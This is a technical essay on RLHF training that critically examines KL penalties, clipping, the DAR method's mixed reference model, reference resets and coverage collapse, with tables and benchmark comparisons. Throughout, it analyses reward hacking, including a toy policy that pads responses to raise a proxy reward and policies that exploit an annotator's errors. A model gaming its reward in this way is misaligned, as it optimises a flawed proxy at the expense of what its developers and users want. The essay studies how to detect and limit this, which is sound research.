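The second reward model is perfect for best-of-n, which ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. The KL-penalised policy depends on that size, so small gaps barely change it. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the second model's result from 0.41 to 0.63.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that small gaps also slow training down. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy actually gives. When it is low, the likely responses all score about the same, so the gradient is small. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

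(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to both the true reward and the proxy, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO against each of seven rewards, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. Five were ordinary reward models trained on different mixtures of responses. The other two were the true reward itself and a version of it with the gaps between scores compressed. They put all seven on a common scale before training. The table shows four of them.

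| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial model's responses | Accuracy on an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the initial model's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the initial model's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and one of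 them is the compressed reward, which has perfect accuracy and low variance by design. The negative correlation with accuracy is therefore weak evidence about reward models in general.

The advantage of a less accurate reward model may not last. In longer runs with a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes declined through reward hacking. Accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less divergence from the initial model. A reward model with high variance speeds up learning, but the policy learns the right thing only if the reward model is also accurate. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

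Other experiments confirm that a reward model can work well with one optimiser and fail with another. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally well in best-of-n sampling, but two of them quickly led to reward hacking under PPO. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on a public benchmark poorly predicted which reward model would train the better policy, and that accuracy on prompts close to the training prompts was a better predictor.

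GRPO's division by the standard deviation can compensate for small gaps between rewards, but it magnifies errors as well as real differences. It helps when the reward model's small gaps are correct, but RLOO would work better when they are unreliable.

### Do the standard remedies conflict?

He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that the usual remedies for the two problems interfere with each other more as training goes on.

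1. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the initial model, and clipping keeps it near the current model, so the policy must stay near both.
2. The current model moves away from the initial model during training.
3. The set of policies near both models therefore shrinks.
4. Some policies with high rewards, which training could reach stably, lie outside this set.

They conclude that ordinary RLHF settles for worse policies than it could reach, and propose penalising both distances in one objective.

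The KL penalty is finite, however, for any policy that gives only responses the initial model could also give, so a large enough gain in reward will outweigh it. In the toy example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 lets the divergence from the initial model grow from 0.27 to 1.97. A developer who finds the policy too close to the initial model can lower β without changing the clipping limit.

The current model moves away from the initial one, but with exact updates it stops where the penalty balances the reward. The region around the current model moves with it. A policy outside the overlap at one step may be well inside it a few steps later, so a small overlap at each step doesn't permanently rule out a policy.

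The penalty still excludes some policies with high proxy rewards, as it is meant to. For example, the toy policy at β = 0.5 gets most of its proxy reward from padding. Excluding such a policy is a loss only if the reward model scores it accurately.

Clipping doesn't change which policy is best under the penalised objective. Where the new and current models agree, every probability ratio is 1, which is inside the clipping limits. The clipped objective therefore has the same gradient there as the unclipped one:

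gradient = E[A · ∇log π(y|x)] − β · ∇KL(π‖π₀)

Here the advantage A is computed from the reward alone, and the penalty is a separate term. This gradient is zero with clipping exactly when it is zero without clipping, so both versions of training have the same stationary points, where the policy stops changing.

The clipped objective is also never higher than the unclipped one, because PPO takes the smaller of two products, and the two objectives are equal at the current model. If the current model already maximises the unclipped objective, no other policy can score higher under the clipped one. The formal version by He and colleagues replaces clipping with a limit on the KL divergence from the current model. The same conclusion holds, because the current model has zero divergence from itself and so always satisfies the limit.

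The paper's preliminary test also gives little reason to think clipping is at fault. It included two PPO variants that penalise both distances, and the one with clipping did slightly better than the one without it.

He and colleagues reasonably reply that real training stops long before the policy settles. Razin and colleagues note that developers usually train for only a few epochs, partly to avoid reward hacking. Two procedures that would eventually reach the same policy can therefore produce very different models in practice. Suppose an excellent response starts with a probability of one in a million. If each batch can raise this by at most 20%, reaching one in ten takes at least 64 batches, even if the response appears in every batch. The KL penalty grows throughout, which weakens the incentive to raise the probability further.

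Huang and colleagues' theorem on coverage collapse shows how much the path of training can matter, including when training uses a KL penalty towards the initial model. The penalty has to be weak for the final policy to come close to the highest possible reward, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best response has become extremely rare. The objective has a good optimum, but training takes exponentially long to reach it.

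The theorem's example involves no clipping, so it doesn't show that clipping and the KL penalty conflict. In the same paper, Huang and colleagues analyse a version of PPO that uses both and regularly replaces the reference model with the current one. They choose clipping limits just wide enough to leave each round's target policy unclipped. At the penalty strength they use, these limits are about 0.14 and 7.4, far wider than the usual 0.8 and 1.2. The penalty determines the target policy, and clipping reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the objective reliably. They recommend tighter clipping when the penalty is stronger.

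He and colleagues' argument is therefore defensible only as a claim about speed. A tight clipping limit and a strong pull towards the initial model can together keep the policy from reaching good responses within a fixed training budget. If so, ordinary PPO should catch up when developers give it more steps, a wider clipping limit or a smaller β. But each of these changes also lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors sooner, so a fair test has to track the true reward as well as the proxy.

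## Penalising distance from the initial and the current model in one objective

He et al. propose replacing the separate KL penalty and clipping rule with a single objective that penalises the policy's distance from both the initial and the current model. Their method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), turns this objective into a form of supervised fine-tuning. DAR had the best average score in every benchmark table they published. But penalising distance from the current model doesn't change the policy that exact training converges to, and the experiments don't show that this penalty caused the gains.

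### Two penalties merge into one

For each prompt, the policy maximises

E[A(x,y)] − β · [α · KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖πₜ)]

Here β sets the total strength of the two penalties, and α, a number between 0 and 1, divides it between them. At α = 1 only the ordinary RLHF penalty remains, and at α = 0 only the penalty on distance from the current model.

Both divergences are averages over the policy's own responses, so they can be added inside one average:

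α · KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖πₜ) = E[log π − α · log π₀ − (1 − α) · log πₜ]

The last two terms are the logarithm of π₀^α · πₜ^(1−α), a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. These values add up to C(x), which is at most 1. Dividing by C(x) gives a proper distribution, π_mix, and the combined penalty becomes KL(π‖π_mix) − log C(x). C(x) doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Penalising both distances is therefore the same as penalising the distance from π_mix, a single reference model between the initial and current models.

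Suppose α = 0.5 and the current model in the toy example has already reached the policy that pads 54% of the time.

| | Plain | Good | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model π₀ | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Current model πₜ | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| √(π₀ · πₜ) | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Mixed reference π_mix | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The mixed reference pads 11% of the time, compared with 27% for an ordinary average of the two models. The rate is lower because the mixed reference is a geometric mean, which gives more weight to the lower of two probabilities.

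He et al. argue that the mixed reference moves closer to the best policy during training, so the penalty discourages high-reward responses less. This helps if the reward model scores those responses accurately. In the table, the current model has learned to pad its responses, so the mixed reference pads eleven times as often as the initial model.

The exact solution follows from the same derivation as for ordinary RLHF, with π_mix in place of π₀:

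π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^α · πₜ(y|x)^(1−α) · exp(A(x,y)/β)

The advantage differs from the score r only by a constant for each prompt, which cancels, so r could replace A here.

Other researchers had already studied such mixtures. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a policy against a geometric mixture of the current and reference models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution for any number of reference models. The closest predecessor is *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). It also penalises distance from the current model to keep updates stable, and distance from the reference model to help avoid reward hacking. Instead of a reward, it uses the probability that people prefer a response to one from the current model. It can therefore handle preferences that form a cycle, which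 the Bradley–Terry model can't represent.

### From the exact solution to weighted fine-tuning

Computing π* directly would again require a sum over every possible response. DAR avoids this with a technique from *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) developed for simulated robots and animated characters. They wanted a reinforcement learning algorithm that used only supervised learning steps, because policy-gradient methods can be unstable. Their algorithm imitates actions it has already tried, weighting each by exp(A/β). Its derivation penalises only distance from the policy that collected the data, and DAR also penalises distance from the initial model.

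The DAR loss takes three steps to derive.

1. Choose the policy that minimises KL(π*‖π). The target comes first here, so the average runs over the target's responses, and the only part that depends on π is the average of −log π(y|x).
2. Sample from the current model, since nobody can sample from π*, and correct for the difference by weighting each response by π*/πₜ. This weight equals (π₀/πₜ)^α · exp(A/β) / Z(x).
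3. Drop the normalising sum Z(x).

The policy then maximises

E[(π₀(y|x)/πₜ(y|x))^α · exp(A(x,y)/β) · log π(y|x)]

where the average runs over the current model's responses. Without the two weights, this would be plain supervised fine-tuning on the model's own output. The first weight shrinks when a response has become more likely since training began. The second grows with the response's advantage.

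Dropping Z(x) is harmless if the policy can match the target on every prompt separately. But Z(x) differs between prompts, and a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so some prompts influence the update more than others. Subtracting the average score matters for the same reason. In the exact solution, a constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels, but in the loss without Z(x), a prompt whose responses all score 9 would count exp(6/β) times as much as one whose responses all score 3. Reward-weighted regression, an older method, used the raw reward, but Peng and colleagues found that subtracting the average was crucial to their algorithm.

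Every weight in this loss is positive. A bad response gets a weight close to zero, and its probability falls only because other responses become more likely. GRPO and RLOO instead push the probability of a below-average response down directly. Qi and colleagues traced collapse to a few such pushes on tokens that had already lost much of their probability. DAR can't produce these pushes, which may be one reason it trains stably, although He and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

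### The algorithm step by step

The program starts with the policy and the current model both equal to the initial model. It then repeats the following steps.

1. The current model generates four responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model, or a language model acting as annotator, scores each response. The program subtracts the mean of the four scores to get the advantages.
3. The program normalises the advantages by subtracting the mean of the whole batch and dividing by the batch's standard deviation.
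4. It computes (π₀/πₜ)^α and exp(A/β) for each response and multiplies them.
5. It replaces any product above 20 with 20.
6. The optimiser adjusts the policy to raise the weighted average of log π(y|x). He and colleagues split each batch of 512 into four updates.
7. The adjusted policy becomes the new current model.

Step 3 differs from GRPO. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences between nearly identical scores. DAR keeps these differences small as long as scores vary more on other prompts in the batch.

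The cap in step 5 prevents exponential weights from becoming so large that the gradient explodes. It matters a great deal at the settings He and colleagues used. In their main experiments β was 0.05, so the advantage weight was exp(20A), which reaches 20 once a response scores just 0.15 standard deviations above average. The table shows the weights for the toy group of two plain responses, one good response and one padded response, treated as a whole batch. This is the first batch, so (π₀/πₜ)^α is 1 throughout.

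| Response | Normalised advantage | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.82 | 0.20 | 0.00000008 |
| Good | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 1.63 | 26, capped at 20 | 150 trillion, capped at 20 |

At β = 0.05, DAR imitates all clearly above-average responses almost equally strongly and nearly ignores clearly below-average ones. The pull towards the initial model mainly affects responses with scores near the average. With α = 0.1, as in the main experiments, a response that has become 1,000 times more likely since training began gets half the weight, so its advantage has to reach 0.18 instead of 0.15 before the weight hits the cap.

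The cap may also explain why the choice of β made little difference. If most weights are at the cap or close to zero, a smaller β hardly changes them. He and colleagues report that DAR performs robustly across different values of β, and they credit the stability of regression. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, an earlier version of the work, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that strengths of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 all worked well with the cap at 20, while 0.1 did worse. A cap of 20 gave better results than the higher and lower caps they tried.

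### Where repeated steps lead

Each step has its own exact solution, and that solution becomes the current model for the next step. To see where this leads, leave out the normalisation and the cap, and suppose that after t steps the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(cₜ · r) for some number cₜ. Putting this into the exact solution gives

π₀^α · [π₀ · exp(cₜ · r)]^(1−α) · exp(r/β) = π₀ · exp([(1 − α) · cₜ + 1/β] · r)

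The new policy has the same form, with a new exponent on the reward. Each step takes away a share α of the old exponent and adds 1/β. Starting from zero, the exponent after t steps is

cₜ = [1 − (1 − α)^t] / (αβ)

When α is above 0, (1 − α)^t shrinks to zero, so the exponent tends to 1/(αβ). The limit is therefore the exact solution of ordinary RLHF with a penalty coefficient of αβ. The table shows the toy example with α = 0.5 and β = 2, so αβ = 1.

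| Step | Exponent | Plain | Good | Padded | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Every row is also an exact solution of ordinary RLHF for some coefficient. For example, the policy after one step is the ordinary solution at a coefficient of 2. So with exact steps, the dual objective reaches only policies that the ordinary KL penalty could also reach. The penalty on distance from the current model only makes the policy approach its limit gradually.

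Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy in their preference-based method also converges to the solution with the reference penalty alone. If the step size shrinks at the right rate, the policy's divergence from that solution after T steps is at most proportional to 1/T.

At α = 0, no term reduces the exponent, so it grows as t/β without limit. With β = 2, the toy policy pads 54% of the time after four steps and more than 99% of the time after ten. Penalising only the distance from the current model therefore gives no lasting protection against reward hacking, however large the penalty.

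Normalising the advantages changes the limit. As the policy settles on fewer kinds of response, their scores tend to become more alike. Dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives the reward more weight relative to both penalties. If the toy prompt were the whole batch, exact steps with α = 0.5 and β = 2 would settle at an exponent of 1.10 instead of 1. But if αβ were below about 0.43, the exponent would grow without bound and the policy would end up padding every time. Without normalisation, a coefficient of 0.43 leads to padding about 70% of the time. The effect is probably weaker in a real batch, where scores vary on at least some of the prompts. Still, αβ is only a rough guide to the behaviour of DAR as implemented.

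The penalties in the main experiments are also set far too weak to keep a single exact step small. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the first step has an exponent of 20 and the limit is 200. An exponent of 20 would raise the probability of a response one standard deviation above average by a factor of 485 million relative to an average one. Real training changes the model much less, because the cap limits the weights and the optimiser makes only four small updates per batch. At these settings, the cap and the small updates probably do more to keep training stable than the penalty on distance from the current model.

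### Benchmark results

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. A larger language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, scored each response from 1 to 10, in place of a separately trained reward model. Its scores agreed with existing human choices between pairs of responses 73% to 75% of the time, so it is an imperfect proxy that a policy could exploit. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained models' responses to 1,000 test prompts with those of the initial model.

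| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.87% | 80.61% | 82.94% | 78.80% |
| RLOO | 77.59% | 87.98% | 85.00% | 83.52% |
| GRPO | 83.03% | 86.93% | 85.50% | 85.15% |
| DAR | 98.27% | 93.16% | 85.84% | 92.42% |

The results are averages over three random seeds, and the spread between seeds was about one percentage point or less, so DAR's lead on the first two tasks is too large to be chance variation. Summarisation accounts for 70% of its average lead over GRPO, and on harmlessness the two methods are practically equal. DAR also beat three methods that learn from the annotator's choices between pairs of responses. The best of these had a mean win rate of 84.59%, and DAR needed about half as many annotations to converge.

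A second set-up changed all three models. It trained Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen3-32B as annotator and GPT-5.1 as judge.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 60.70% | 61.73% | 72.50% | 64.98% |
| RLOO | 68.80% | 84.52% | 76.63% | 76.65% |
| GRPO | 68.27% | 77.72% | 79.63% | 75.21% |
| DAR | 80.07% | 86.46% | 81.28% | 82.60% |

DAR again led on every task, so the first result is unlikely to have depended on one annotator or one judge. Most of its lead again came from summarisation, and it beat the best competitor by less than two points on each of the other two tasks.

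The third experiment is closer to ordinary RLHF. He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human helpfulness judgements, against a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They used stronger penalties here, with α and β both set to 0.5. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations out of 10, and the AlpacaEval column gives length-adjusted win rates against the initial model.

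| Method | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | MT-Bench response length | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.334 | 7.769 | 1,340 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the best of four | 8.378 | 7.838 | 1,343 | 49.80% |
| GRPO | 8.425 | 7.856 | 1,559 | 50.50% |
| RLOO | 8.409 | 7.893 | 1,580 | 52.25% |
| DAR | 8.538 | 7.931 | 1,358 | 54.17% |

DAR improved the scores with almost no change in response length, whereas RLOO and GRPO made responses 16% to 18% longer. This suggests that DAR relied less on length to raise its scores. But the gains are small, and MT-Bench has only 80 conversations. In a similar experiment in *Direct Advantage Regression*, DAR scored 8.526 and RLOO 8.502, with spreads of about 0.07, so their scores were indistinguishable.

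Training time hardly differed between the methods. DAR took 12.54 minutes per batch on two GPUs, compared with 12.69 for RLOO, 12.85 for GRPO and 14.10 for PPO.

He and colleagues also varied α on the helpfulness task, keeping β at 0.05. Performance and response length both rose as α fell. At α = 0, the policy wrote unnecessarily long responses, and 8% of them lacked the token that ends a response. They describe this as reward hacking. The result agrees with the calculation above and shows that the pull towards the initial model is useful at α = 0.1, even though the cap hides much of its effect. However, at a fixed β, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 also weakens the pull towards the initial model fivefold. This alone could explain the better performance at low α, just as lowering the penalty coefficient might improve performance in ordinary RLHF.

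### Imitating the best samples explains part of the lead

The main table omits iterative best-of-four fine-tuning, a simple competitor that *Direct Advantage Regression* had included. In this method, the current model generates four responses to each prompt and the policy imitates the one with the highest score, with no penalty for distance from the initial or the current model. The earlier paper used the same models and judge, and its DAR results for summaries and harmlessness are identical to the later ones. It also reports average response lengths in characters.

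| Method | Summaries | Length | Helpfulness | Length | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 80.23% | 162 | 88.33% | 379 | 84.59% | 49 |
| Best-of-four fine-tuning | 98.07% | 409 | 88.26% | 502 | 84.37% | 51 |
| DAR | 98.27% | 250 | 92.67% | 362 | 85.84% | 51 |

Best-of-four fine-tuning matched DAR on summaries, the task where DAR's lead over GRPO is largest. Much of that lead therefore probably comes from imitating high-scoring samples. DAR at β = 0.05 comes close to doing this, since it gives all clearly above-average responses the same weight. Over the three tasks, best-of-four fine-tuning's mean win rate of 90.2% is five points above GRPO's and would have put it second in the main table.

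Length may also affect these win rates, which are not adjusted for it. DAR's summaries were 54% longer than RLOO's. The extra length may be a real improvement, since a longer summary can cover more of the original post, but the judge may also favour longer text.

The helpfulness results support DAR better. Its responses were slightly shorter than RLOO's and much shorter than those from best-of-four fine-tuning, yet its win rate was 4 percentage points higher than either's. The two penalties may have helped, but DAR also learns from every above-average response and makes four updates per batch, while best-of-four fine-tuning learns from one response per prompt and makes one update per batch.

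### The PPO comparison changed several things at once

He et al. tested the second penalty most directly by comparing PPO with two variants that penalise both distances. They used the helpfulness task, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the annotator during training and the judge afterwards. The table lists the strength of each penalty, with α and β multiplied out.

| | PPO | Dual-PPO | Dual-PPO with clipping |
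|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on distance from initial model | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Penalty on distance from current model | 0 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average score from annotator | 9.07 | 9.52 | 9.58 |
| Win rate over initial model | 80.87% | 88.40% | 90.37% |
| Win rate over PPO | – | 58.52% | 60.39% |

Both variants did better than PPO, but they also used three times its learning rate, a quarter as many passes over each batch, and a three to five times weaker penalty on distance from the initial model. Any of these differences could have raised their scores.

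The better of the two variants hardly uses the second penalty. Its penalty on the distance from the current model has a strength of only 0.001, so it is nearly the same as ordinary PPO with a coefficient of 0.01. He and colleagues had tried 0.01 when searching for PPO's settings and settled on 0.03, so the weaker penalty on distance from the initial model probably isn't the whole explanation either. That leaves the learning rate and the number of passes as likely causes. Running ordinary PPO with the variants' learning rate and a single pass would show whether they are.

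The second penalty also has few chances to affect training in PPO. Like clipping, it has no effect on the first update on a fresh batch, because the policy and the current model are still identical.

In a related test, He and colleagues measured the distance from the current model in the opposite direction, as KL(πₜ‖π). Training became steadier, but the final reward was lower. They take this as a reason to prefer KL(π‖πₜ), which DAR's derivation also requires.

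### The variant that collapsed had no cap

He and colleagues also tested whether DAR's regression step, which turns the objective into weighted fine-tuning, was necessary. They built a variant, DAO, that optimises the same dual objective with an ordinary policy gradient, and compared it with DAR on summarisation and helpfulness tasks. DAO's reward collapsed during training, while DAR's rose steadily and ended higher. Dual-PPO varied much more between seeds than DAR, which they attribute to Dual-PPO's dependence on an accurate value model. They conclude that the regression step is crucial to DAR's success.

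The collapse supports this conclusion only in part, because DAO also lost the cap. Its other settings came from DAR, including α and β. At the start of each batch, where the policy equals the current model, DAO's gradient is

E[(A − αβ · log(πₜ/π₀)) · ∇log πₜ(y|x)]

This is plain REINFORCE with an ordinary KL penalty whose coefficient is αβ. If α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the coefficient is 0.005, far below the 0.03 that He and colleagues chose for RLOO. DAO also had no clipping, so only the learning rate and a penalty that is zero at the start of every batch limited how strongly a single response could push the policy. An unclipped policy gradient with settings tuned for another algorithm may well collapse whatever its objective. Adding a clipping rule to DAO, or removing the cap from DAR, would show how much of the difference comes from regression.

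### The reward–KL plots use two different distances

He et al. also plotted reward against KL divergence while varying β for each method. DAR reached higher rewards at lower divergences on all three tasks. They see this as strong support for the mixed reference model.

The plots show distance from the initial model for every method except DAR, for which they combine the distances from the initial and current models in proportions set by α, which was 0.1. A policy's distance from the initial model therefore counts for at most a tenth of its actual size. For example, the toy policy that pads 54% of the time has a divergence of 1.97 from the initial model. If it has stopped changing, its distance from the current model is zero, so the combined distance is at most 0.20. This hacked policy would therefore appear about ten times closer to the initial model in a plot for DAR than in one for RLOO.

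A common measure would also make the result easier to interpret. The exact solutions of ordinary RLHF give the highest possible average proxy reward at each divergence from the initial model. If another policy had a higher reward at the same divergence, it would score higher on the penalised objective, so the solution wouldn't be optimal. No choice of reference model can exceed this limit. DAR could still do better than PPO or GRPO by getting closer to the limit with the same amount of training, but that would mean it optimises better, not that it has access to better policies.

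Qwen2-72B-Instruct supplied both the training scores and the rewards in these plots. The plots therefore show how well each method raises the proxy reward, and a policy that exploited the annotator's errors would look successful in them.

### Testing for reward hacking and for the second penalty

No experiment included a gold reward, so the results can't show when the true reward stops rising while the proxy continues to rise. The GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-5.1 judgements partly make up for this, because neither judge was used in training and both preferred DAR. But the win rates in the main experiment come from each method's best checkpoint out of ten. Although this treats all the methods alike, it would hide any later decline caused by reward hacking. The HelpSteer2 experiment does use the final checkpoint, and DAR's nearly constant response length there is the best sign that it resists at least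 one common form of hacking.

The main comparison is fairer than the PPO test in other respects. PPO, RLOO, GRPO and DAR shared a learning rate, and He and colleagues tuned the penalty coefficients for each method. For RLOO and GRPO, they tried 0.005, which equals αβ for DAR, but chose 0.03 for RLOO and 0.04 for GRPO. A weaker penalty on distance from the initial model is therefore unlikely to explain all of DAR's lead over these two methods. However, they tried 20 combinations of α and β for DAR, and only five or six coefficients for each of the other methods.

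A cleaner test of the second penalty would vary α while keeping αβ fixed. Exact training would then have the same limit each time, and only the pull towards the current model would change. For example, α = 0.1 with β = 0.5 and α = 0.5 with β = 0.1 both give αβ = 0.05. He and colleagues' search range contained both pairs, but their published ablations change α and β one at a time. Because β also affects how many weights reach the cap, researchers running this test would have to report the share of capped weights or adjust the cap to keep that share equal.

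## Resetting the reference model and penalising large gradients

DAR pulls the policy towards a mixture of the initial and current models. Resetting the reference is a simpler method, which starts with the initial model as the reference and replaces it with the current model from time to time. A strong KL penalty can then stabilise training between resets without keeping the policy close to the initial model for the whole run.

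If training found the exact optimum, resetting the reference model would achieve no more than weakening the KL penalty. In some experiments, however, resets have produced much better models. They may keep good responses common enough to learn from, or they may lead to policies on which the reward model makes fewer errors. If the second explanation is right, developers can get the same benefit without a reference model by penalising large gradients.

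### Where resets come from

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, introduced resets for DPO and two related methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, which shifts probability to responses that nobody has compared. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this is hard to reverse during training because DPO's loss flattens once the policy separates the two responses much more widely than the reference model does. Copying the policy into the reference resets this extra separation to zero, so the loss is curved again.

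They tried two versions, which they call trust-region methods. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference model at fixed intervals, such as every 512 steps. A soft update moves the reference model's weights partway towards the policy's after every step.

In a dialogue test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, ordinary and trust-region methods did equally well while the policy stayed near the initial model. As the policy moved further away, the ordinary methods got worse sooner, and the trust-region methods reached a higher peak. Lowering β did not close the gap. GPT-4 scored quality on only 150 prompts. On AlpacaEval, hard updates raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO from 18.2% to 27.7%, though the figure for ordinary DPO came from an earlier paper. For a Llama 3 model already tuned to follow instructions, the gain was only 2.5 points. Soft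 updates did worse than ordinary DPO on both tasks with a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Resets also spread to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* changed the reference model whenever it retrained the reward model. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning tasks, reset the reference when the reward stopped rising. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProRL's developers did this because the KL penalty eventually outweighs the reward.

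### Exact resets only weaken the penalty

Call the training between two resets a round. If training finds the exact optimum in every round, the policy after round k is

πₖ(y|x) ∝ πₖ₋₁(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The first round starts from π₀, and each later round multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds,

πₖ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(k · r(x,y)/β)

This is the exact solution of ordinary RLHF with a coefficient of β/k. In the toy example, four rounds at β = 2 end at the same policy as one run at β = 0.5, which pads 54% of the time. More rounds lead to more padding because nothing still ties the policy to the initial model. DAR avoids this only by keeping some weight on the initial model, which gives it a lasting coefficient of αβ.

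Resets therefore can't improve the policy that exact training would reach. They can help only because real training is inexact, so two runs with the same target end with different policies.

### Keeping the best response common

Huang and colleagues explain the benefit through coverage collapse, in which training makes the best response too rare to learn from. They define a policy's response coverage as

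C(π) = E[1 / π(best responses | x)]

where the average runs over prompts. For each prompt, the fraction is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, so a lower number means better coverage. If the good response is the best one in the toy example, the initial model's coverage is 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Their theorem about REINFORCE puts numbers on how rare the best response can become while the average reward rises, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty. Let s be the shortfall from the highest possible reward that a developer will accept. For any s up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a task with three kinds of response:

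| Response | Reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second best | 1 − 3s | 1/3 |
| Worthless, at least 1/s of them | 0 | 1/2 in total |

Before training can settle within s of the highest reward, the best response's probability must fall below

7 · exp(−1/(4√s))

At s = 0.0001, the probability of the best response falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion, and training then needs at least 57 billion steps at the highest learning rate the theorem covers. At s = 0.001, the theorem guarantees only that the probability falls to about one in 390 and that training needs at least about 700 steps. Getting stuck also does little harm here, since a policy that always gives the second-best response loses only 3s.

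With a fixed reference model, β can be at most about 2.2s in this task, which is too weak to prevent the collapse.

Resets remove the need for a weak penalty. In an exact round, the highest-scoring response gains probability relative to every other response, so coverage can only improve. Real rounds are inexact, but Huang and colleagues prove that if each one ends close enough to its target, then on most prompts the policy gives a best response at least half as often as the initial model did throughout training. With 30 rounds and an initial coverage of 6, the proof requires the KL divergence from each round's target to stay below about 0.0000007, though resets may work without meeting this condition.

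Huang and colleagues also ran both methods with exact gradients on a task with a larger gap, where the second-best response is worth 0.8 and the best one starts with a probability of 1/16.

| Method | β | Steps to an average reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference model | 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

With resets every 100 steps, training reached 0.99 in its 30th round. By the identity above, 30 exact rounds with a coefficient of 1.28 have the same target as one run with a coefficient of 0.043, which is almost exactly what the run with a fixed reference used. The two runs therefore had nearly the same target policy, and the one with resets got there in 40% of the steps.

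The full guarantees, which also cover sampled gradients, apply to a simplified policy that adjusts one layer of weights on top of fixed features. For that policy, the number of steps grows roughly as the cube of 1/s rather than exponentially. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should train each round close to its optimum, whereas developers usually make only one to four updates on each batch.

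This theory assumes the reward is correct, so it does not address reward hacking. If the toy policy trains on the proxy reward, the padded response counts as the best one. Coverage, measured by the proxy, improves from 100 under the initial model to 1.9 at β = 0.5, while the true reward falls from 0.38 to −0.15. An algorithm that preserves coverage will therefore find the padded response more reliably.

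### Flat optima and accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on errors in the reward. They argue that hacked policies tend to lie at sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, a language-model judge may give a wrong answer a high mark because of an odd arrangement of brackets, then give it a lower mark when the brackets are removed, even though the meaning is the same.

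1. Training that keeps the gradient small favours flat optima, where small changes to the policy's weights hardly lower the average proxy reward. This is a familiar result from supervised learning.
2. At a flat optimum, the policy rarely gives two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. If it did, a small change in its weights would shift its responses enough to change the average reward.
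3. The true reward should differ little between similar responses, so a large difference in proxy reward between them is a sign of error.

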